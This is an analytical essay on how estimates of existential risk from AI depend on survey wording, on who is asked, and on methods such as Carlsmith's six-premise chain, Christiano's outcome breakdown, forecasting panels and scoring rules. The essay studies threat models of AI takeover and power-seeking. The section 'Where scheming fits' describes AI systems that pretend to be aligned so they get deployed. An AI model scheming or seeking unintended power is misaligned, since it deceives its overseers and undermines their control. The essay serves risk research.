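Wording has a much larger effect on answers to AI Impacts' questions about when AI will overtake humans. This affects risk estimates too, because an estimate of the risk by 2050 or 2100 depends heavily on when that happens.

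In a 2023 survey, some researchers were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. Both dates now look poor as forecasts, though the gap between them still shows how much wording can affect the answer. The gap was also over 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

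Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the task group read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other difference is that only the occupation group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. It seems likely that this exercise explains much of the gap. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate, perhaps a priest or a live-in carer, will be more reluctant to say that machines can do every job.

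A journalist could accurately report either that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people by mid-century or that they don't expect it in the lifetime of most people alive today, depending on which of this survey's questions the report cited.

The survey also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each milestone would be that likely. The other half saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the fixed-probability group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, which would have given 2040 and 2057 separately.

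To see what this does to a short-range probability, suppose that the chance of reaching the milestone is the same every year. If it reaches 50% after *m* years, the chance within ten years is

$$1 - 0.5^{10/m},$$

which is about 33% when *m* is 17 and 18% when *m* is 34. So merely swapping the blank from years to probabilities can nearly halve the implied chance of human-level AI within a decade. Anchoring may be responsible here as well, since the figure of 50 years on the form suggests that 50 years is a reasonable time to have to wait.

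Nearly everyone who gives a p(doom) answers a fixed-years question, such as "How likely is extinction within ten years?" Nobody seems to have tried asking instead, "How many years until there is a 10% chance that AI has killed everyone?" If the effect seen for milestones also applies to disasters, researchers would sound more worried when answering the second question.

### Asking what worries people most

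In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London avoided probabilities entirely. In June and July 2024 they surveyed people who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read the 3,718 answers to it and gave each one up to three labels.

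Malicious use ranked first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that the media and policymakers give extinction, and argue that researchers see AI as a more normal technology than the public debate suggests.

This question measures salience, meaning what comes to mind first. If you ask parents what worries them most about their child's school, few will say "a fire". Their answers tell you very little about how likely they think a fire is, and wouldn't justify removing the fire alarms. Similarly, a researcher can worry day to day about misinformation from AI, which they think is almost certain, and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

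The figure is also somewhat low because O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Some of those answers would probably count as loss of control in the 2023 survey. Adding both to the figure gives 8.4%, or less if some answers had more than one of these labels.

AI Impacts' data suggest that the two surveys are compatible. Its 2023 respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. So researchers in both surveys worried a lot about misinformation, and about half of those asked for a probability of extinction gave 10% or more.

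Still, nearly half of researchers say 10% or more when asked for a number, while fewer than one in ten mention anything similar unprompted. If they really believed that their field had a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity, we might expect it to be the first thing they wrote in the box. The gap suggests that for many researchers the number isn't something they normally believe or act on, but may be an honest answer they worked out in half a minute.

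The public shows a similar pattern. When pollsters asked British adults to list three likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any, about 9% mentioned AI and 58% mentioned climate change. But someone who ranked AI fourth would have left it out, even if they found the risk alarming.

A newer survey asked AI researchers another kind of question, and more than half of the respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 7 November 2026). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Opinion has probably shifted, but the surveys asked different questions and may have reached different kinds of researchers, so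 we can't say by how much. We also can't infer a probability from a preference for slowing down. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might still want to slow down, and someone who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

### Leading questions and missing answers

Critics of the 2023 survey have argued that its questions were slanted and that the wrong people answered them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They think asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and leaves no room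 for other ways of thinking about risk.

Grace replies that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. Her team also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. This answers the charge that the survey dwelt on doom from the start, but asking for the probability of extinction still leads respondents more subtly, by suggesting that it is a serious possibility and making 0% look like a careless answer. The public's answers to the odds question show how differently people can respond when the page suggests that tiny probabilities are normal.

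The complaint about who answered starts from the response rate. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers and 15% took part. If worried researchers were keener to reply, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. The UCL survey has the same problem, and by this measure it is worse. O'Donovan and colleagues contacted 99,516 people, offered no payment and analysed answers from about 4%. (Their own figure of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.)

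If researchers who would say 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 47% who gave such answers to the general extinction question would correspond to about 31% of the researchers invited, which is still a large share. The median is more sensitive to this kind of response bias. Among respondents, 58% put at least 5% on an "extremely bad" outcome. If researchers with that view were also twice as likely to respond, they would make up about 41% of those invited, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%.

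AI Impacts has decent evidence against a bias that large. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered $50 so that people without a strong interest would take part. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few could have left in protest when they reached the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. These researchers are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of extinction.

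The sample also had some smaller imbalances. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher medians for extinction, so their lower response rate would bias the results toward lower estimates.

A more serious weakness, which Grace admits, is that the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some researchers also mentioned other disasters in their written comments, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction alone. Reporting the result as a 5% chance of extinction probably overstates what the median researcher believes.

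### The same words put to different people

Answers can differ widely even when the wording stays the same. In 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 70% of US voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At a public Harvard lecture in March 2026, 93% of the audience agreed before the speaker began.

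The speaker was Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) also asked the audience a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' general extinction question. The 89 people who answered both before and after the event averaged 50.5% beforehand, about three times the researchers' average. In February, organisers of a summit for people who work on existential risk had asked attendees a similar question, and 59 agreed to share their answers.

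| Group | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, Oct 2023 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment; no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | the same, if companies develop AI "largely unimpeded" | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |
| Leaders in existential risk, Feb 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34.1% |

Differences in who answered probably explain most of these gaps. People who go to an evening lecture on a book with that title are likely to be interested in the idea or already convinced of it, and most people with careers in existential risk think the risk is large. The 2026 surveys also came after more than two years of rapid progress in AI.

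The Harvard question also differed from the original in ways that could matter. It assumed that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out most of the ways governments might reduce the danger. The audience also chose from seven labelled ranges instead of writing a number. The ranges ran from "under 5%" to "above 95%", with "roughly a coin flip" in the middle. Kestin and Soares converted each choice to the midpoint of its range. The seven midpoints average exactly 50%, so random choices would be expected to give almost the same result as the audience's answers.

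About an hour later, 61% of the audience chose the same range again, so they clearly weren't answering at random. But anyone who was unsure and picked the middle option counted as a 50%. The scale also had a single box for everything under 5%, so people who estimated 4% and people who estimated one in a billion would have given the same answer.

The second round shows how much argument can change people's answers when the question stays the same. After a 13-minute talk, a longer discussion that included counterarguments, and questions from the floor, the average rose to 56.9%. Nine of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject gave a higher range and none gave a lower one, while two of the ten self-described experts went down and none went up. Some of the rise may have been politeness towards the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. The average change of about six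 points is small compared with the 34-point gap that already existed between this audience and the AI researchers before the talk.

The leaders in existential risk disagreed with each other almost as much as the groups did, with answers from 5% to 95%. They had all read the same sentence, but their comments suggest that they understood "disempowerment" differently, which may explain some of that 90-point range. One put extinction itself below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not even be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no humans like us around. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own lives today.

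## What changes when the risk is split into specific failure modes?

The leaders in existential risk disagreed partly because a single question covered several different futures. One remedy is to give each future its own probability, as Paul Christiano did in 2023 after people misinterpreted some numbers he had given on a podcast.

His list separates dying from having a bad future, because people might survive an AI takeover. "Most humans die" means more than half die, and "powerful AI" means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

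| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| ... by systems that humans build | 15% |
| ... by smarter systems that AI builds later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| ... because of a takeover | 11% |
| ... for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

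The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia. The 22% already includes the 11% for deadly takeovers.

A journalist could report Christiano's p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% and quote him correctly each time. Someone who read 20% in one article and 46% in another might conclude that he had become much more worried or had contradicted himself.

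Christiano asked readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. The figures also assume that people make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. If nobody made any effort, he thought the 15% would rise to about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning. His ten-year period starts when somebody builds powerful AI, so the list can't be compared directly with the figure he gave Patel in 2026, which covered the coming year.

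### Carlsmith's six premises

Christiano split doom by outcome. Another approach is to split a single outcome into the steps that lead to it. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered one failure mode, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

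Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming that all the earlier ones were true. In 2023, a panel of superforecasters paid by Open Philanthropy to review the argument did the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Chance of getting this far (Carlsmith) | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would affect them | 65% | 65% | 80% |
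| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
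| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

His total is the product,

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note has no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. Doubling premise 3 to 80% would have been enough, and so would raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value.

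Small changes to the probability of each premise can change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to every premise (capped at 100%) raises the total to about 13%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to about 1.6%. Few people could say whether their own credence in premise 3 was 30% or 50%, yet uncertainty of that size in every premise can change the total by a factor of eight. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also found that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

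If the total is that unstable, the main benefit of splitting the risk is probably that it shows where people disagree. Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its premises, and two of them arrived at a total of 2%. The philosopher David Wallace gave 10% to premise 1, 95% to premise 4 and 75% to premise 5. An anonymous reviewer gave 90% to premise 1 and 10% to premise 4. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow, Wallace's estimate should rise to nearly 20% while the anonymous reviewer's should barely move, a difference their identical totals don't show.

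The superforecasters' total was 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's original figure, but they were *more* worried than he was about the first three premises. They expected powerful AI sooner and thought it would be harder to align. They differed from him in expecting people to catch the problem before it did enormous damage, or to recover afterwards. So a critic who wanted to persuade Carlsmith would do better to argue about warning signs and recovery than about whether the technology is possible. (The superforecasters' medians multiply to only 0.2%. The median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product needn't match anybody's total.)

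### Where scheming fits

An AI could look attractive to deploy because it is pretending to be aligned, which researchers call scheming. Carlsmith discussed scheming under premise 3 but didn't give it a probability. He thought it was a possible but fairly specific scenario, since the system would have to care about being deployed, gain enough from it, and deceive people who would probably be looking for deception.

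He did give a number in a separate 2023 report on scheming. If developers use ordinary training methods to produce an AI that pursues goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme, he thought there was roughly a 25% chance that it would.

The 25% can't replace the 40% in premise 3, because premise 3 can be true without any scheming. A company might knowingly deploy an unreliable system because the system is very profitable, or because a competitor is about to deploy something worse. Scheming also needn't lead to disaster, since developers may catch the system or keep it away from anything important. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the total at 0.5% in his review, thought catastrophe mostly depended on either long-lasting deception coordinated across many AI systems or a very sudden jump in their abilities. For someone with his view, evidence about scheming matters more than almost anything else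 in the chain.

### Steps that depend on each other

The multiplication is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. This is harder than it sounds.

Suppose that three safeguards must all fail for a disaster to happen, and that governments are either good or bad at dealing with AI, with a 50% chance of each. Each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing if governments are good at it and an 80% chance if they are bad. Considered alone, each has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying three 50%s gives 12.5%. But the right answer is

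$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^3) = 26\%,$$

more than twice as high. If two safeguards have already failed, governments are probably bad at this, and the chance that the third fails is about 76%.

Carlsmith's premises have the same structure. In a world where premise 4 is true, companies have deployed dangerous systems, people have probably ignored warnings, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. Someone estimating premise 5 has to imagine that world and its governments, which may be much less competent than the ones they expect. Carlsmith lists this difficulty among the biases of his method. It could partly explain the superforecasters' 5% estimate for premise 5, although they may just be more confident that people can recover.

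### Missing routes and double counting

A chain of premises also leaves out every other route to the same outcome, so Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. For example, someone might build a power-seeking system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, because he was estimating only the risk from power-seeking AI. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, put the risk through the six premises at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

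A good list of the ways AI might kill everyone makes it easier to notice what a risk estimate leaves out. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman have tried to classify them, with example scenarios for each class, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains in his blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). With such a classification, a person whose p(doom) covers only one class can say so.

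People who start from a list of dangers are more likely to count the same disaster twice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more, assuming organisations carry on as they are. Those 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%, so their sum can't be the chance that at least one of the harms happens.

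For any set of events, that chance lies between the largest single probability and the sum:

$$\max_i P(A_i) \;\le\; P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i P(A_i)\Big).$$

If eighteen risks each have a probability of exactly 10%, the probability that at least one occurs could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. It would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but they overlap a lot. An engineered pandemic could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The study also lists "competitive dynamics", which is dangerous mainly because a race makes other disasters more likely.

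The threshold for "catastrophic" is also lower than the word suggests. According to MIT's online summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina caused about $160 billion in damage, so an AI disaster could do much less financial damage than that and still qualify. The 10% for any of these risks is therefore compatible with a very low probability of extinction.

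### Do long chains force low answers?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump got through the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

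Yudkowsky used this example to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He thought Silver had probably imagined the later stages without updating on the surprising news that Trump had survived the earlier ones. People who split up an event also forget alternative routes to it, and they avoid extreme probabilities because 95% sounds overconfident. If six steps each really have a 95% chance, the outcome has a 74% chance, but a cautious person who says 80% for each step gets 26%. With enough steps, such a person can make almost anything look unlikely, and a sceptic has a motive to keep adding them. Yudkowsky recommended never using the method.

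Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work by listing everything that could go wrong. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he saw only one likely route to success. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine that several surprising things have already happened. But he still thought the method was good because it makes people think through the steps and protects them from overoptimistic plans. Businesses use it successfully to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in a large forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters used it all the time.

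Kaufman's examples are mostly of things people do often, which makes the steps easier to estimate. A company that knows how many visitors click a button can correct its figures next month, but there are no past cases of civilisations building powerful AI to check estimates against. The method is therefore likely to be less reliable for AI, though skipping the steps and guessing the total directly does not by itself make the estimate more reliable.

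A small survey in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, suggests roughly how much the chain lowers people's answers. The 42 respondents, all interested in AI risk, gave probabilities for each step of a chain like Carlsmith's and for the total risk, assuming in both cases that somebody would invent human-level AI. The average answers to the steps multiplied to 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. For the 14 people who considered themselves experts or nearly so, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

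The chain lowered the estimate by about a fifth to a quarter, far less than Yudkowsky's criticism might suggest. Routes missing from the chain and respondents adjusting one answer to fit the other could each explain some of the gap. The difference can be larger for individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo's figures for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

Carlsmith tried to check for the problem by compressing his argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He admitted that the check is weak because he was used to thinking in six steps and had deliberately made the two versions consistent.

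### "Dissolving" the risk

The contest essay goes on to argue that even 18.7% is much too high. It borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to study why we see no aliens. Suppose God flipped a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations for heads and none for tails. The average is five billion, which is misleading because it describes neither possible universe. Seeing no aliens wouldn't be surprising, since there was a 50% chance of tails.

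The essay applies this to AI with a program that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher.

The results bunch at the low end because one very low answer lowers the total more than a high one can raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that total unchanged. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gives 1.6% as the best single estimate.

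This figure, a geometric mean of odds, drew most of the criticism. To calculate it, you convert each of the *n* probabilities *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root and convert the result back into a probability. Forecasters often combine different people's estimates this way, and there are decent arguments for doing so. But the method gives strange answers when each probability applies to a different world we might be in.

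Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 49%. The overall chance of disaster is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives only 9%. A safety measure that costs 15 units and would prevent a loss of 100 saves 25 units on average, so it is worth its cost. Anyone who used the 9% would turn it down because they would expect it to save only 9 units. The essay's results show the same problem. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

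One critic put the ordinary mean of the 5,000 results at 9.65%. The random draws can't have lowered this mean, because the mean of the products of independent draws equals the product of their means. The 18.7% was higher because the essay had also used geometric means of odds to average the answers to each step, and most of those answers were high. So the essay got 18.7% by taking geometric means of odds before multiplying, and 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of odds after multiplying.

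Picking each step's probability from a different person also ignores the correlation between one person's answers. Suppose one respondent says 90% for each of six steps and another says 30%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53% and 0.07%, which average about 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of about 5%. Real respondents are less consistent, but people who think alignment is hard tend to be pessimistic about the later steps too.

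The result also depends on the assumption that disaster happens only if several things all go wrong. Soares, reviewing Carlsmith, argued that survival instead requires several things to go right. If he is correct, the same method would make survival look unlikely. The essay acknowledges that its results hold only under quite specific assumptions about structure.

The analysis acknowledges a reasonable case for the ordinary mean but argues that the spread of results matters more than any average. This part of the argument is sound. A person who learns that their house has either safe wiring or very dangerous wiring should find out which before deciding how much insurance to buy. In the survey, the most useful question to resolve was whether people could contain a misbehaving AI before it disempowered everyone. The self-described experts gave a 76% chance that people couldn't, compared with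 57% among all respondents, and this difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the two groups' totals.

### What a panel of experts expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about several disasters of different sizes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers.

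The smallest disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. This definition covers both an AI takeover and a plane crash caused by an AI's mistake. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if one happened at all, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

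The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
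|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts gave probabilities of serious harm from AI ranging from 0.08% to 62%. A headline writer could cite the 62% to suggest experts expect a disaster, or the 0.08% to suggest they see almost no danger.

The 2% and the 10% each assume a particular speed of progress, so neither is an overall estimate. The 10% is more relevant to readers who think that AI is already more than a capable assistant. The two figures resemble some from the institute's 2022 tournament. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in that tournament gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100, and AI experts gave 12%. But the same experts gave both 2026 figures, for two different speeds of progress, whereas the 2022 figures came from two groups of people.

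The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The median was 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario, compared with about 30% if progress is slow. Some experts doubted that the risk from AI could be separated from other risks, since they expected AI to play a part in almost any future war or pandemic.

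### Turning extinction into questions about the next few years

Even a precise estimate for 2100 is of little use to anyone who wants to know by 2030 whether things are going badly. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to link long-term estimates to earlier events. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and which earlier events would change that probability most. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

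Suppose a researcher puts extinction at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a certain warning event by 2030, and that she would move to 30% if it happened and to 5% if it didn't. Her numbers fit together, because

$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 10\%.$$

In 2030 everyone can see whether the event happened and whether she changed her mind as promised. An event is most informative if it is reasonably likely and would change her estimate a lot. A city-destroying attack by robots next year would change most people's estimates, but hardly anybody expects one, so we learn little by asking about it.

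Eight superforecasters rated the questions. Those that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, such as whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The experts cared more about whether anyone had aligned an advanced system. Because the study had so few participants, and all of them were either worried experts or sceptical superforecasters, it can't show whether this difference comes from their training or their level of worry.

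### Which failure modes can anyone check?

A forecast resolves when a neutral judge can say whether the event happened. Judging this is much easier for some outcomes in this debate than for others.

| Outcome | Who estimated or defined it | Could a judge settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | Forecasting Research Institute | Usually, though people may dispute how far AI was the cause |
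| AI systems block at least 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election, or freeze assets, movement or internet access on a set scale | McCaslin and colleagues | Yes |
| AI leads to the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | Forecasting Research Institute | The deaths, yes; the cause might be unclear after a war |
| Power-seeking AI causes $1 trillion of damage | Carlsmith | The damage, yes; whether the AI was seeking power, perhaps not |
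| The population falls below 5,000, with AI as a direct cause | McCaslin and colleagues | In principle, but hardly anybody would be left to judge |
| AI takeover | Christiano | Only in clear-cut cases |
| Humanity is permanently disempowered, or irreversibly damages its future | Carlsmith, Christiano | No |

The outcomes people worry about most are generally the hardest to check. The word "permanently" makes a forecast that people will lose control to AI especially hard to check, because they could still regain control after fifty years without it.

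The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. It wanted to ask about existential catastrophe broadly, including a dystopia from which humanity never recovers, but couldn't find satisfactory criteria. It settled on extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year. The worried group gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2100, and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. The definition is exact, but confirming that a collapse meets it could take a million years. It also leaves out a violent AI takeover that kills billions of people and spares the rest, which many worried people would call doom.

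The institute also asked about a simpler event, the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from different views on whether civilisation could recover from a catastrophe, which has little to do with AI.

Carlsmith's sixth premise can't be resolved because it is about whether losing control would be a catastrophe for the value of the future. The superforecasters gave it 40% and he gave it 95%. As he pointed out, this disagreement is largely about ethics, and skill at forecasting elections or wars doesn't particularly help with it. Readers who want a pure forecast can stop at premise 5, where Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.4% and the superforecasters' medians to about 0.5%.

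Even a well-defined question can leave out something important. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the *initial public release* of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that foreign nationals lose access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models Anthropic had already released. The order didn't count because the question covered only initial releases.

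## Can anyone tell whether such an estimate is any good?

Even when a question is defined exactly, a listener has to decide whether to trust the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can tell whether an estimate of extinction risk is trustworthy, so governments shouldn't use such estimates. They ask readers to imagine the two of them predicting an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would act on that figure without asking for their evidence.

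Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government has to meet a higher standard than a gambler. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby needn't explain them, because nobody has to accept the bet. But a government that restricts the open release of AI models because of a probability burdens people who may think the probability is nonsense. It owes them an explanation, which the forecaster has to supply. They think the explanation could be based only on past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's record.

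### Past cases, theory and track records

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of similar drivers. They have to decide who counts as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. This choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the term "superforecasting", gives the example of a forecaster in 2015 who wanted a base rate for Greece leaving the euro. The forecaster could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried base rates from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these involved building a superintelligent machine or losing control of one, which are the main things we are uncertain about.

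A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but scientists can estimate the risk because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how much dust it would take to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are future research and how governments respond, and nobody has equations for those. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive from the number of computations a brain performs. Those estimates rest on much shakier assumptions than the asteroid calculation, and they don't address loss of control.

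A forecaster without past cases or a theory can still point to their track record. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor return to the example of aliens. If a good election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't become more worried, because being good at forecasting elections isn't evidence of being good at forecasting alien landings. They think extinction by AI is just as different from anything forecasters have practised on.

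They accept that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to academics forecasting extinction. They think these particular forecasts lack support, though that could change. They would also trust a forecaster with a good record on AI milestones to predict more milestones. We therefore need to ask how far a good record on one kind of question supports forecasts on another, and to answer that we need to know how people score forecasts.

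### How forecasts are scored

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating their true credence. For a forecaster with credence *p* who states *q*, the expected Brier score is

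$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

She can't do anything about the first term, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

| Stated probability | Brier, event doesn't happen | Brier, event happens | Log, event doesn't happen | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

If extinction happens, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, a forecast of 0% gets the best score, so whenever people can compare scores, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability will have the best one. The margin is also tiny. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 10%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first will have given that outcome a 99% probability and the second 90%. An observer who had trusted the two equally should then favour the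 first by about 52 to 48.

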